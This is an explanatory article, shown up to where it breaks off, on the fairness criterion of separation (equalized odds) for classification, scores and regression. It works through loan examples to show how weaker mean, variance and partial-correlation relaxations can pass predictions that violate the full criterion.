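# Separation: equalized odds for arbitrary predictions, and its relaxations

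## What does separation require, and how does it extend equalized odds?

Separation is a fairness criterion for predictions about people. It requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, the prediction be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race, sex or age. Banks, courts and employers use statistical predictions to decide whom to lend to, release or hire, and researchers use separation to check whether errors in those predictions affect one group more than another. When the outcome and prediction are both yes or no, the criterion is called equalized odds, and checking it requires comparing two rates across groups. The general form also covers scores, outcomes with many values, and forecasts of quantities such as income.

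A loan decision illustrates the four variables. The response Y is the actual outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The protected attribute A is the applicant's group. The features X are what the bank knows when it decides, such as income and credit history. The bank uses X, and sometimes A, to compute a prediction R, which here is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".

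Two variables are independent when knowledge of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds inside every slice of the population that shares a value of the third. Statisticians write R ⊥ A | Y for "R is independent of A given Y". In the notation of Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, the condition on the probabilities (or densities) is

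p(r, a | y) = p(r | y) · p(a | y)

for every value y that can occur. For the bank this means that, among applicants who repay, an applicant's group is of no help in guessing whether the bank approved the loan, and likewise among applicants who default. Across all applicants taken together, the group may help a good deal.

### Equalized odds in a table of loans

The name "equalized odds" comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who define it as independence of the prediction and A conditional on Y. For binary variables they reduce the definition to a single equation, which must hold both at y = 1 and at y = 0:

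P(R = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(R = 1 | A = 1, Y = y).

At y = 1 the equation compares true positive rates, the share of actual repayers whom the bank approves. At y = 0 it compares false positive rates, the share of actual defaulters whom the bank approves. (Analysts who predict default often label default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the names of the two errors.)

In this example, a bank has two groups of 100 applicants. Group 1 has 80 repayers and 20 defaulters; group 2 has 40 repayers and 60 defaulters. The example assumes the bank knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which real lenders usually don't know.

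| Group | Repayers approved | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Defaulters refused | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 12 | 48 | 42 |

The true positive rate is 60/80 = 0.75 in group 1 and 30/40 = 0.75 in group 2. The false positive rate is 4/20 = 0.2 in group 1 and 12/60 = 0.2 in group 2. Equalized odds hold exactly, yet the bank approves 64 applicants from group 1 and 42 from group 2. The approval rates differ because each is 0.75 times the group's share of repayers plus 0.2 times its share of defaulters, and those shares differ between the groups. Equalized odds permit any difference in approvals that comes entirely from a difference in repayment.

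Equalized odds guarantees equal overall accuracy only when the groups have the same share of repayers. In the table, the bank decides correctly on 76 applicants in group 1 (60 + 16) and 78 in group 2 (30 + 48), so accuracy differs even though equalized odds holds. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) makes a common simplification when it describes equalized odds as strictly stronger than equal accuracy, but it is right that equal accuracy can hide very different errors. Suppose the bank wrongly refused 24 repayers in group 1, wrongly approved 24 defaulters in group 2, and made no other mistakes. Accuracy would be 76 per cent in both groups, but every error would harm the applicant in group 1 and favour the applicant in group 2.

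Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of R, A and Y. In the loan example, an auditor can check the criterion from the eight inner counts of the table, without the features X or the formula behind R.

### The general definition

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) say that the variables R, A and Y satisfy separation if R is independent of A given Y (R ⊥ A | Y). They motivate this general definition by assuming that people with the same value of Y have an equal claim to acceptance, and so requiring independence within each such group. Whether the recorded outcome should be used this way is disputed.

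Separation has the same formula as the 2016 definition of equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues noted that their definition applies to targets and attributes "taking values in any space", then worked out the binary case as the most important one. The terminology has since changed. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use "equalized odds" when R and Y are binary, and "separation" for the generalization to arbitrary, possibly continuous R and Y. Recent papers, including Xu (2026), *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, make the same distinction.

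An equivalent form reads the condition in the other direction: once Y is known, R reveals nothing more about A. Bayes' rule shows why. For any values with positive probability,

P(A = a | R = r, Y = y) = P(R = r | A = a, Y = y) · P(A = a | Y = y) / P(R = r | Y = y).

Under separation, the first factor on the right equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave P(A = a | Y = y). The prediction adds no information about A beyond what the truth already gives, a point made in nearly these words in slides for a talk on the original paper (fatml, 2016).

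The loan table illustrates this. Group 1 makes up two thirds of all repayers (80 of 120), of the approved repayers (60 of 90) and of the refused repayers (20 of 30). Its share of defaulters is one quarter, both overall (20 of 80) and among those approved (4 of 16) or refused (16 of 64). Someone who already knows whether an applicant repaid therefore learns nothing about the applicant's group from the bank's decision. Without that knowledge, the decision is informative, since group 1 makes up 60 per cent of all approvals and 38 per cent of all refusals. The conditional mutual information between R and A given Y measures how much R still reveals about A once Y is known, and as Xu restates, it is zero exactly when separation holds.

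The general condition shrinks to equalized odds in a few steps:

1. Divide both sides of p(r, a | y) = p(r | y) · p(a | y) by p(a | y). This gives P(R = r | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = r | Y = y).
2. The right-hand side does not contain a. The left-hand side must therefore take the same value in every group, for each r and each y.
3. With R and Y both binary there are four combinations of r and y, hence four equalities between any two groups.
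4. Two of them are redundant. Within a group and an outcome, the probabilities of R = 0 and R = 1 add up to one, so equality at r = 1 forces equality at r = 0.
5. What remains is equality of P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the true positive rate, and of P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the false positive rate.

The converse also holds. If the two rates are equal across groups, so are all four probabilities, and each equals its average over groups, P(R = r | Y = y). R is therefore conditionally independent of group given Y, so in the binary case equalized odds is equivalent to separation.

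These steps do not limit A to two groups, and A can combine several attributes by giving each combination, such as Black women, its own value. Predictions that satisfy separation for race and for sex individually may still violate it for the combination of the two. Suppose a bank's repaying applicants include equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the bank approves all the Black men and white women but refuses all the others. The true positive rate is then one half for each race and each sex, but either one or zero for each combination. Kearns and colleagues, whom Grazioso and colleagues follow on this point, named this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

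### Many-valued outcomes, scores and real numbers

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into those who will repay on time, repay late or default. Separation then requires that for each true outcome j and each prediction k, the probability P(R = k | Y = j) be the same in every group. This means the groups must have the same confusion matrix, a table whose rows show the share of each prediction for a given true outcome. With K outcomes, each pair of groups must agree on K(K − 1) separate numbers, which is two in the binary case, six for three outcomes and ninety for ten.

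Equal shares of correct predictions do not guarantee separation. Suppose the bank recognizes 60 per cent of late payers in both groups, but mistakes the rest for punctual payers in group 1 and for defaulters in group 2. Separation then fails badly. Some earlier work treated equality of the correct shares as the many-valued version of equalized odds, but Grazioso and colleagues show that it is a weaker condition, which they call diagonal equality. They also warn against reducing such a problem to a series of yes-or-no questions. Comparing "late" with "everything else" would merge the two kinds of mistake and hide the difference between the groups. Making all the error shares equal across groups does guarantee separation, because each row of the matrix sums to one and the error shares therefore determine the correct share.

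Suppose the outcome is again repayment or default, but R is a credit score from 0 to 100. Separation then requires that the distribution of repayers' scores be the same in every group, and likewise for defaulters. Equal average scores are not enough, because the probability of scoring above t given the outcome must be the same in every group for every threshold t.

These probabilities are the coordinates of a familiar diagram. The ROC curve of a score (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. For group a, the point at threshold t is

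C_a(t) = ( P(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), P(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) ).

As Hardt and colleagues observe, the score satisfies separation if and only if C_a(t) is the same point for all groups at every t. Two groups' curves can overlap completely without meeting this condition. If a score satisfies separation and we subtract ten points from everyone in group 2, the curves still overlap, since each group can still reach the same combinations of rates. But group 2 now reaches each point at a threshold ten points lower than group 1 does, so a bank with a single cut-off of 60 will approve a smaller share of group 2's repayers if any of their new scores fall between 50 and 60. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and reserve "identical" for curves that agree at every threshold, as separation requires.

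In regression both Y and R are real numbers. Let Y be the sum that a borrower pays back on a loan of 10,000 dollars, and R the bank's forecast of it. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) write the criterion in a form that applies directly to this case. It requires the whole distribution of the prediction, given A = a and Y = y, to be the same for all groups at every y. Suppose that, among borrowers who pay back exactly 7,000 dollars, the forecasts for group 1 all lie between 6,500 and 7,500, while those for group 2 range from 4,000 to 10,000. Separation fails even if both sets of forecasts average 7,000. A bank that lends only on forecasts above 6,000 would turn away some of these borrowers from group 2 and none from group 1. For this reason, Baer and colleagues call separation a strong criterion, and mention weaker versions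 that compare only the conditional mean, or the mean and the variance.

Forecasts can satisfy separation without being accurate. For example, a forecast that overshoots every borrower's repayment by exactly 1,000 dollars satisfies it because the error is the same for everyone.

### Three properties

**If a prediction R satisfies separation, so does any function of R.** Let f be a function and B a set of possible values of f(R). Then f(R) lies in B exactly when R lies in the set of values that f maps into B. Under separation, the probability that R lies in that set, given Y = y and A = a, does not depend on a, so the probability that f(R) lies in B does not depend on a either. A threshold is the special case in which f(r) is 1 for r above t and 0 otherwise, so a bank whose score satisfies separation can apply the same cut-off to every group, whatever the cut-off is, and its decisions will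 satisfy equalized odds.

The proof requires f to depend only on R. A cut-off that differs by group depends on both R and A, so it can violate separation even if R satisfies it. Many models first condense the features into an internal representation and compute the prediction from that. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses the same argument to show that if the representation is independent of A given Y, then every score or decision that depends only on the representation satisfies separation.

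Equalized odds at a single threshold does not imply separation. Suppose three quarters of repayers in each group score above 60, but those above 60 all score about 70 in group 1 and about 90 in group 2. The true positive rates are then equal at a cut-off of 60 but not at 80. An audit of the bank's final decisions could therefore find equalized odds even though the score violates separation.

**The perfect prediction R = Y satisfies separation.** Among people with Y = y, the prediction is always y, whatever their group. In the loan example, both groups would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, with 80 approvals in one group and 40 in the other. Hardt and colleagues emphasize this property because it means separation never rules out complete accuracy. Baer and colleagues object that it matters much less outside classification, where the response usually contains noise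 that no forecast can predict.

**A constant prediction also satisfies separation.** Both rates are 1 in every group if the bank approves everyone, and 0 if it refuses everyone. A lottery that ignores the applicant passes as well, because both rates equal the chance of winning. Satisfying separation therefore doesn't show that a prediction is useful, and anyone who enforces it has to require accuracy separately.

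The last two properties both hold because any prediction of the form R = g(Y, N) satisfies separation, where g is any function and N is random noise independent of the pair (Y, A). Once Y is fixed at y, the prediction is g(y, N), and its distribution depends only on the noise, which is the same in every group. The perfect prediction depends only on Y, the lottery depends only on N, and a constant depends on neither. A noisy reading of Y depends on both, and it also satisfies separation if the noise is the same in every group. A bank cannot compute such a reading directly, because it has X and not Y when it makes the decision.

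### Independence, sufficiency and calibration

Two other criteria use the same variables. *Independence*, also called demographic parity, requires R ⊥ A, so that predictions have the same distribution in every group regardless of outcomes. *Sufficiency* requires Y ⊥ A | R, so that people who receive the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes in every group.

The loan table satisfies neither independence nor sufficiency. Independence fails because the bank approves 64 per cent of group 1 and 42 per cent of group 2. Sufficiency fails because about 94 per cent of approved applicants in group 1 repay (60 of 64), against about 71 per cent in group 2 (30 of 42). So approval is a more reliable sign of repayment in group 1, although the bank's error rates are the same for both groups.

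*Calibration by group* requires the average response to be r among the people in each group who receive prediction r. For example, 70 per cent of the people in group 2 with a predicted repayment probability of 0.7 must repay. For a yes-or-no response, calibration by group implies sufficiency, because the average determines the whole distribution of Y. Barocas and colleagues prove a near-converse, that any score satisfying sufficiency can be calibrated by group by relabelling its values in the same way for all groups. For a real-valued response, calibration by group may not imply sufficiency, because two groups can have the same average outcome but different spreads. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

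Neither independence nor separation implies the other. The loan table satisfies separation but not independence. To see independence without separation, suppose the bank approves 40 applicants from each group, choosing only repayers in group 1 and drawing at random in group 2, where it would expect to pick 16 repayers and 24 defaulters. The approval rates are equal, but the false positive rate is 0 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. Ritov and colleagues treat both criteria as instances of conditional parity, which differ only in whether one compares groups with nothing held fixed, as in independence, or with the outcome held fixed, as in separation. To show how much the choice of what to hold fixed matters, they use graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, which admitted 44 per cent of male and 35 per cent of female applicants. With the department held fixed, the same decisions showed a small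 bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that admitted few people.

### When the response is continuous

The definition also applies to a continuous Y, with the technical proviso that it must hold for almost every value y, but it is harder to check. In the loan table, many applicants share each outcome, so an auditor can sort them by outcome and count. If Y is the exact sum repaid, perhaps only one borrower in the data repaid 4,217.36 dollars. That borrower belongs to one group and received one forecast. With only one borrower in each row of the table, the auditor cannot calculate rates or compare the groups.

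More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. When Y has separate, repeating values, one can split the data by value and run an ordinary test of independence in each part. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that such tests eventually reach the right answer while keeping false alarms under control. But for a continuous Y, Shah and Peters had already proved that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time under every distribution where conditional independence holds, it also detects any actual violation at most 5 per cent of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. They point out that the result still applies when one of the variables only marks which of two groups a case belongs to, as A does here.

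The reason is that a continuous number can encode extra information in its digits. Suppose the digits of Y far beyond the tenth decimal place encoded the borrower's group. The exact value of Y would then determine A, so R could reveal nothing more about A, and separation would hold trivially. But anyone measuring Y with ordinary precision could not distinguish this case from one in which those digits are random and the forecasts clearly violate separation. A test that keeps its false-alarm rate low in the first case will therefore rarely detect the violation in the second.

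Nobody expects repayments to behave like this, so we can assume that they do not. If the distribution of R and A changes only gradually as Y changes, borrowers who repaid 4,200 and 4,230 dollars can stand in for one another, and tests with real power exist. Without such an assumption, the difficulty remains even under a more lenient standard. Sutherland allows the test to exceed its permitted false-alarm rate at any finite sample size, provided that, for each distribution separately, the rate meets the limit as the sample grows. Even then, for variables with a joint density, no test detects every violation with a probability that approaches one, although some tests do better than chance against all of them.

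Rounding is the obvious remedy, but it implicitly makes the same assumption. An auditor who groups repayments into bands of 1,000 dollars can use a table again, but the table conditions on the band instead of Y. Within the band from 5,000 to 6,000 dollars, borrowers in group 1 may cluster near 5,900 and those in group 2 near 5,100. The perfect forecast R = Y then differs between the groups inside the band, so the auditor would report a violation even though the forecast satisfies separation exactly.

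When the protected attribute is continuous too, such as age in years and days, there are neither outcome classes nor groups. The definition R ⊥ A | Y still applies, but there are no longer two distributions to compare. *FairReweighing* (2025), a paper on fair regression, notes that almost no existing measure of separation for regression can handle this case, because they require A to divide people into a limited number of groups.

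## How can separation be weakened to means and variances?

The two weaker versions of separation that Baer and colleagues mention compare only a summary of the predictions at each outcome, not their whole distribution. *Conditional-mean separation* requires the average prediction at each outcome to be the same in every group:

E(R | Y = y, A = a) = E(R | Y = y) for every a and y.

*Mean-and-variance separation* requires this and also

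Var(R | Y = y, A = a) = Var(R | Y = y) for every a and y.

Among the borrowers who pay back exactly 7,000 dollars of a 10,000-dollar loan, conditional-mean separation requires the bank's forecasts to have the same average in every group. Mean-and-variance separation also requires them to have the same variance.

These conditions are easier to check than separation. An analyst can plot the average forecast against the sum repaid for each group and see whether the curves coincide. Comparing entire distributions at each sum takes far more data. The average is also enough for some purposes. If the bank charges a fixed fee plus a percentage of its forecast, conditional-mean separation guarantees that, among borrowers who repay the same sum, each group pays the same amount on average.

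### When the mean is enough

If R can only be 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1:

E(R | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = y, A = a).

When the prediction is binary, equal means imply equal distributions, so conditional-mean separation is the same condition as separation. If Y is also binary, both are equalized odds. Requiring equal variances as well adds no further constraint, because a binary variable with mean p has variance p(1 − p).

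With three possible predictions, such as 0, 1 and 2, the mean no longer determines the distribution. A group that always receives 1 has the same mean as a group that receives 0 and 2 equally often. The mean and variance together do determine the distribution, because the three probabilities must sum to one and give the right mean and mean square, and these three linear equations have only one solution. With four or more possible values, two groups can have the same mean and variance but different distributions.

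Separation is equivalent to conditional-mean separation for every bounded function of R. A threshold rule is one such function, and its average is the share of people it approves. Conditional-mean separation of R alone guarantees equal conditional means only for linear functions of R. It doesn't guarantee equal average fees if a bank's fee rises more and more steeply with the forecast.

In classification, a yes-or-no decision usually comes from a real-valued score f(X), with approval when the score is positive, so it matters a great deal whether one averages the decision or the score. Equalized odds requires the average decision to be equal across groups at each outcome. Several training methods instead equalize the average score, which is a different condition but easier to impose. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes these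 "linear relaxations", which replace the indicator of a positive score with the score itself. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a classifier can satisfy many of the relaxed constraints in use and still be "surprisingly unfair".

### What equal means and variances let through

Simple distributions can show how this happens. The example below compares three possible sets of forecasts for people with the same outcome y, with money measured in thousands of dollars.

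| Forecasts at outcome y | Mean | Variance | Share above y | Share above y + 1.5 | Share above y + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y − 1 or y + 1, equally often | y | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| y − 3 or y + 3, equally often | y | 9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| y + 2 with probability 0.2, y − 0.5 with probability 0.8 | y | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose that, among people with outcome y, group 1 receives forecasts of y ± 1 and group 2 receives forecasts of y ± 3, with both values equally likely in each group. The averages agree, so conditional-mean separation holds at y, but a bank that lends only on forecasts above y + 2 approves half of group 2 and nobody in group 1. If the bank lowers its cut-off to y − 2, it approves everyone in group 1 but still only half of group 2. A difference in spread thus favours the group with the wider spread at strict cut-offs and the other group at lenient ones.

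Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, object to conditional expectations for this reason, and illustrate the problem with a simulation. They drew 1,000 outcomes between −10 and 10 without regard to group, and made predictions by adding Gaussian noise to each outcome. When the noise differed between groups only in variance, a classifier that used both the prediction and the outcome identified the group with a balanced accuracy of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. Their estimate of the conditional mutual information, scaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.32, compared with about zero when both groups had the same noise and 0.89 when one group's predictions were shifted.

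Adding the variance condition rules out the pair y ± 1 and y ± 3, but not the pair in the first and last rows of the table, which both have a variance of 1 (for the last row, 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 1). A cut-off of y + 1.5 still approves 20 per cent of the group in the last row and none of the group in the first. Lowering the cut-off to y approves 50 per cent of the first row's group and still 20 per cent of the last row's. The two distributions differ in skewness, which neither the mean nor the variance measures.

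Even when the means and variances match, a cut-off can approve almost everyone in one group and almost no one in the other. Suppose each group has 101 borrowers, all of whom repay 7,000 dollars. In group 1 the bank forecasts 7,010 dollars for a hundred of them and 6,000 for the last. In group 2 it forecasts 6,990 for a hundred and 8,000 for the last. Both sets of forecasts average 7,000 and have a standard deviation of 100, yet a cut-off of 7,000 approves a hundred borrowers in group 1 and only one in group 2. The harm depends on the sharp cut-off. Most of the forecasts differ between the groups by only 20 dollars, so hardly anyone would notice if the bank used them to set a price instead.

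Equal variances do limit the gap at cut-offs far from the average. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of a group at least t above its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ² is the variance. The shares for two groups with the same mean and variance therefore cannot differ by more than this limit. With σ = 1, it is 31 per cent at t = 1.5 and 10 per cent at t = 3. Close to the mean, the limit approaches 100 per cent and is useless, as the 101 borrowers illustrate.

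If each group's predictions at each outcome follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the mean and variance determine the whole distribution, so mean-and-variance separation is equivalent to separation. Baer and colleagues construct a predictor of this kind, although equalizing the variances can require adding random noise to some people's predictions.

When the cut-offs are known in advance, comparing the groups at those cut-offs may work better than comparing moments. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) do this for independence in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, where they choose a few values of the prediction and prescribe what share of each group must fall below each one. Applying the same constraints within each outcome would equalize approval rates at the bank's actual cut-off, but would not guarantee equal rates if the bank later moved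 it.

Violating one of these relaxations proves that separation fails, but satisfying it does not prove that separation holds. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) defines a "separation gap" as how far E(R | Y, A) is from E(R | Y) on average, and derives lower bounds on the gap. If a lower bound is positive, the conditional means differ, so separation fails.

### Equalized correlations

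Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, go further and drop the comparison at each separate outcome. They had proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, it can take exponential time to find an accurate classifier that even approximately satisfies equalized odds, so they looked for a condition that is easy to impose. Their *equalized correlations* is one equation in covariances taken over the whole population:

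cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A).

Here A must be a number, so we code two groups as 0 and 1. If the predictor is a weighted sum of the features, the equation is linear in the weights, and standard optimization methods can handle it.

To see what the equation means, fit a straight line that predicts R from Y, and keep the residual, the part of R that the line misses. Do the same for A. The covariance between the two residuals is

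cov(R, A) − cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A) / var(Y).

Setting this to zero and multiplying by var(Y) gives equalized correlations. The correlation between the residuals is the *partial correlation* of R and A given Y, as defined in *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation* (Otneim and Tjøstheim, 2019). Equalized correlations therefore requires R and A to have no linear association beyond what a linear dependence on Y accounts for. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) describes zero partial correlation as the weaker, second-order version of conditional independence. Test theorists were already judging fairness by partial correlations in 1971.

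The loan table, in which equalized odds holds, satisfies the equation. With group 1 coded as 1 and group 2 as 0, cov(R, A) is 0.055, var(Y) is 0.24, cov(R, Y) is 0.132 and cov(Y, A) is 0.1, so both sides equal 0.0132.

In Theorem 4, Woodworth and colleagues assume that the features, attribute and response are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. They prove that a linear predictor then satisfies equalized correlations if and only if it satisfies separation, and that the predictor with the smallest squared error among all those that satisfy separation is linear.

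The equivalence follows from a special property of Gaussian variables. If R is linear, then R, A and Y are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance of R and A given Y = y is the same at every y:

cov(R, A | Y = y) = cov(R, A) − cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A) / var(Y).

Equalized correlations makes the right-hand side zero. For Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence, so R is independent of A given Y.

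For the second claim, the proof first looks for the best predictor of any shape under equalized correlations alone. Minimizing the squared error with a Lagrange multiplier λ, separately for each X and A, gives (with all variables measured from their means)

R = E(Y | X, A) + (λ/2) · [var(Y) · A − cov(Y, A) · E(Y | X, A)].

In the Gaussian case, E(Y | X, A) is linear, so this R is also linear and, by the equivalence, satisfies full separation. Since R is the best predictor under the weaker condition, it is also the best under full separation.

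The theorem never applies exactly to race or sex, because a variable with two values is not Gaussian. Instead of assuming Gaussian variables, suppose that R = b₀ + b₁Y + dA + ε, where the noise ε is independent of Y and A. Then d = 0 implies separation, and the residual covariance is zero exactly when d = 0, provided that A is not a linear function of Y. This model requires the same slope and the same noise distribution in every group. Those are substantial assumptions, because a fairness audit may be looking for differences in spread and shape.

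**Theorem 5: correcting the best linear predictor.** Let R̂ be the linear function of X and A with the smallest squared error, and again measure all variables from their means. Woodworth and colleagues show that the best linear predictor satisfying equalized correlations is

R* = R̂ − α · (A − R̂ · cov(Y, A) / var(Y)),

where

α = [cov(Y, A) − cov(R̂, Y) · cov(Y, A) / var(Y)] / [var(A) − 2 · cov(Y, A)² / var(Y) + cov(R̂, Y) · cov(Y, A)² / var(Y)²].

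Suppose that Y and A both have variance 1, that their covariance is 0.5, and that cov(R̂, Y) is 0.5, so that R̂ explains half the variance of Y. The covariance of R̂ with A is then 0.5, a general property of least squares. Equalized correlations would allow only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula gives α = 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, and hence

R* = R̂ − 0.4 · (A − 0.5 · R̂) = 1.2 · R̂ − 0.4 · A.

The corrected predictor has covariance 0.2 with A and 0.4 with Y, and 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.5, as the condition requires. The correction multiplies the original prediction by 1.2 and lowers it when A is high. In this example, the mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

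A bank that has already fitted R̂ can make this correction without the individual features, using only R̂, A, and the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y. By the theorem, no other linear predictor that satisfies the condition has a smaller squared error than R*. This holds without a Gaussian assumption, but R* then need not satisfy separation.

### Covariance at each outcome

Between separation and equalized correlations, Woodworth and colleagues mention an intermediate condition: the covariance of R and A is zero at each value of Y. When A is binary, this is conditional-mean separation. To see why, fix y, let p be the share of people with A = 1 among those with that outcome, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average predictions in the two groups. Then

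cov(R, A | Y = y) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

If both groups occur at y, the factor p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when m₁ = m₀. If only one group occurs, there is nothing to compare.

With more than two groups, the equivalence requires a separate 0-or-1 variable for each group. If the groups are instead numbered 1, 2 and 3, the covariance between prediction and group number can be zero even when the groups' average predictions differ. This happens, for example, when the three groups are the same size and their average predictions are 0, 1 and 0.

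The same problem arises with a continuous attribute. A bank's forecasts could be too low for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers and still have no covariance with age. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022) warns more generally that linear constraints like this can miss a non-linear dependence on a continuous attribute.

### How the conditions rank

From strongest to weakest, the conditions appear to form a chain:

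separation ⇒ mean-and-variance separation ⇒ conditional-mean separation ⇒ zero covariance at each outcome ⇒ equalized correlations.

The first two implications hold because equal distributions have equal means and variances (where these exist). The third holds for any numerical A, because if the average of R at outcome y does not depend on A, then R and A have zero covariance at that outcome. The forecasts in the table above show that neither of the first two implications can be reversed, and the three numbered groups show that the third can't be either.

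The last implication fails in general. Woodworth and colleagues write that zero conditional covariance "generally implies" equalized correlations. The law of total covariance shows what it takes:

cov(R, A) = E[cov(R, A | Y)] + cov(E[R | Y], E[A | Y]).

Zero covariance at each outcome removes the first term on the right. Equalized correlations then requires the second term to equal cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A) / var(Y). This is true if either E[R | Y] or E[A | Y] is a linear function of Y. A binary Y always meets this condition, because a straight line passes through any two points. Woodworth and colleagues assume a binary target when they derive their predictor. With three or more outcomes, zero covariance at each outcome does not always imply equalized correlations.

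Separation does not imply equalized correlations. For example, let Y be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let R = Y². Let A be 1 with probability 0.8 when Y is −1 or 1, and with probability 0.2 when Y is 0. Separation holds because R is a function of Y alone. Since cov(R, Y) is zero by symmetry, equalized correlations would require cov(R, A) to be zero, but it is 2/15. The partial correlation of R and A given Y is about 0.58.

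The same problem arises with a more realistic predictor than Y². Suppose equal numbers of borrowers repay nothing, 5,000 dollars and 10,000 dollars. The bank's forecasts are perfect except that they are capped at 5,000 dollars, so borrowers who repay 10,000 also receive a forecast of 5,000. Group 1 makes up 20 per cent of the borrowers who repay nothing and 80 per cent of those at each of the other two levels. Separation holds exactly because everyone with the same outcome receives the same forecast, yet the partial correlation between forecast and group is one third. An auditor who relied on that correlation would wrongly report a violation.

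Two variables can have a partial correlation close to 1 even when they are conditionally independent. Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, take a standard Gaussian variable and two others that each equal its square plus independent noise of variance σ². The latter two are conditionally independent given the first, but their partial correlation is 2/(2 + σ²), or 0.95 when σ² = 0.1. Linear regression on the Gaussian variable removes none of its influence, because that influence is purely quadratic.

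Subtracting the curves E[R | Y] and E[A | Y] from R and A, instead of straight lines, would remove these false alarms. The covariance of the residuals would then be the average of the conditional covariances, which is zero whenever separation holds. But this average can also be zero because positive and negative terms cancel, so equalized correlations can miss real violations even when Y is binary. For example, suppose the repayers and defaulters are the same as in the loan table, but the bank decides as follows.

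| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 of 80 (85%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 2 | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Among repayers, the covariance between approval and membership of group 1 is 0.05. Among defaulters it is −0.075. Repayers are 60 per cent of all applicants and defaulters 40 per cent, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.075 = 0, and equalized correlations holds. Yet the bank judges group 2 less accurately, wrongly refusing its repayers more than twice as often as those from group 1 and wrongly approving its defaulters five times as often. With a binary Y, a predictor that favours the same group at both outcomes violates the equation, because the two covariances then have the same sign. But a predictor that is accurate for one group and poor for the other can satisfy it, even though equalized odds is supposed to exclude such predictors.

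Otneim and Tjøstheim quote a result from Baba, Shibata and Sibuya (2004). For a pair of variables, the matrix of partial variances and covariances equals the matrix of conditional ones if and only if both conditional means are linear in Y and the conditional matrix is the same at every Y. Gaussian variables and some others meet this condition. Group membership rarely does, because a binary A has variance p(1 − p) at outcome y, where p is the group's share at that outcome, and this variance usually changes when p does. Equalized correlations requires less than a full match between the matrices, but without one we lose the usual justification for treating a partial correlation as a summary of what happens at each outcome.

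### Equal error is a different requirement

Some researchers use "equalized odds" in regression for a condition outside this chain. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, define it through the largest difference between any two groups in a performance measure, such as mean squared error. With mean squared error as the measure, a regression satisfies equalized odds if that error is the same in every group.

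At a fixed outcome, squared error and mean-and-variance separation are closely related, because

E[(R − y)² | Y = y, A = a] = Var(R | Y = y, A = a) + [E(R | Y = y, A = a) − y]².

If the prediction's mean and variance at y are the same in every group, so is its squared error at y. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) relaxes sufficiency in a parallel way, requiring only that the mean and variance of Y given a representation of the features be the same in every group. It justifies this by noting that squared error depends only on the mean and variance.

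But a group's overall mean squared error averages over that group's own outcomes:

MSE(a) = Σ P(Y = y | A = a) · E[(R − y)² | Y = y, A = a], summed over y.

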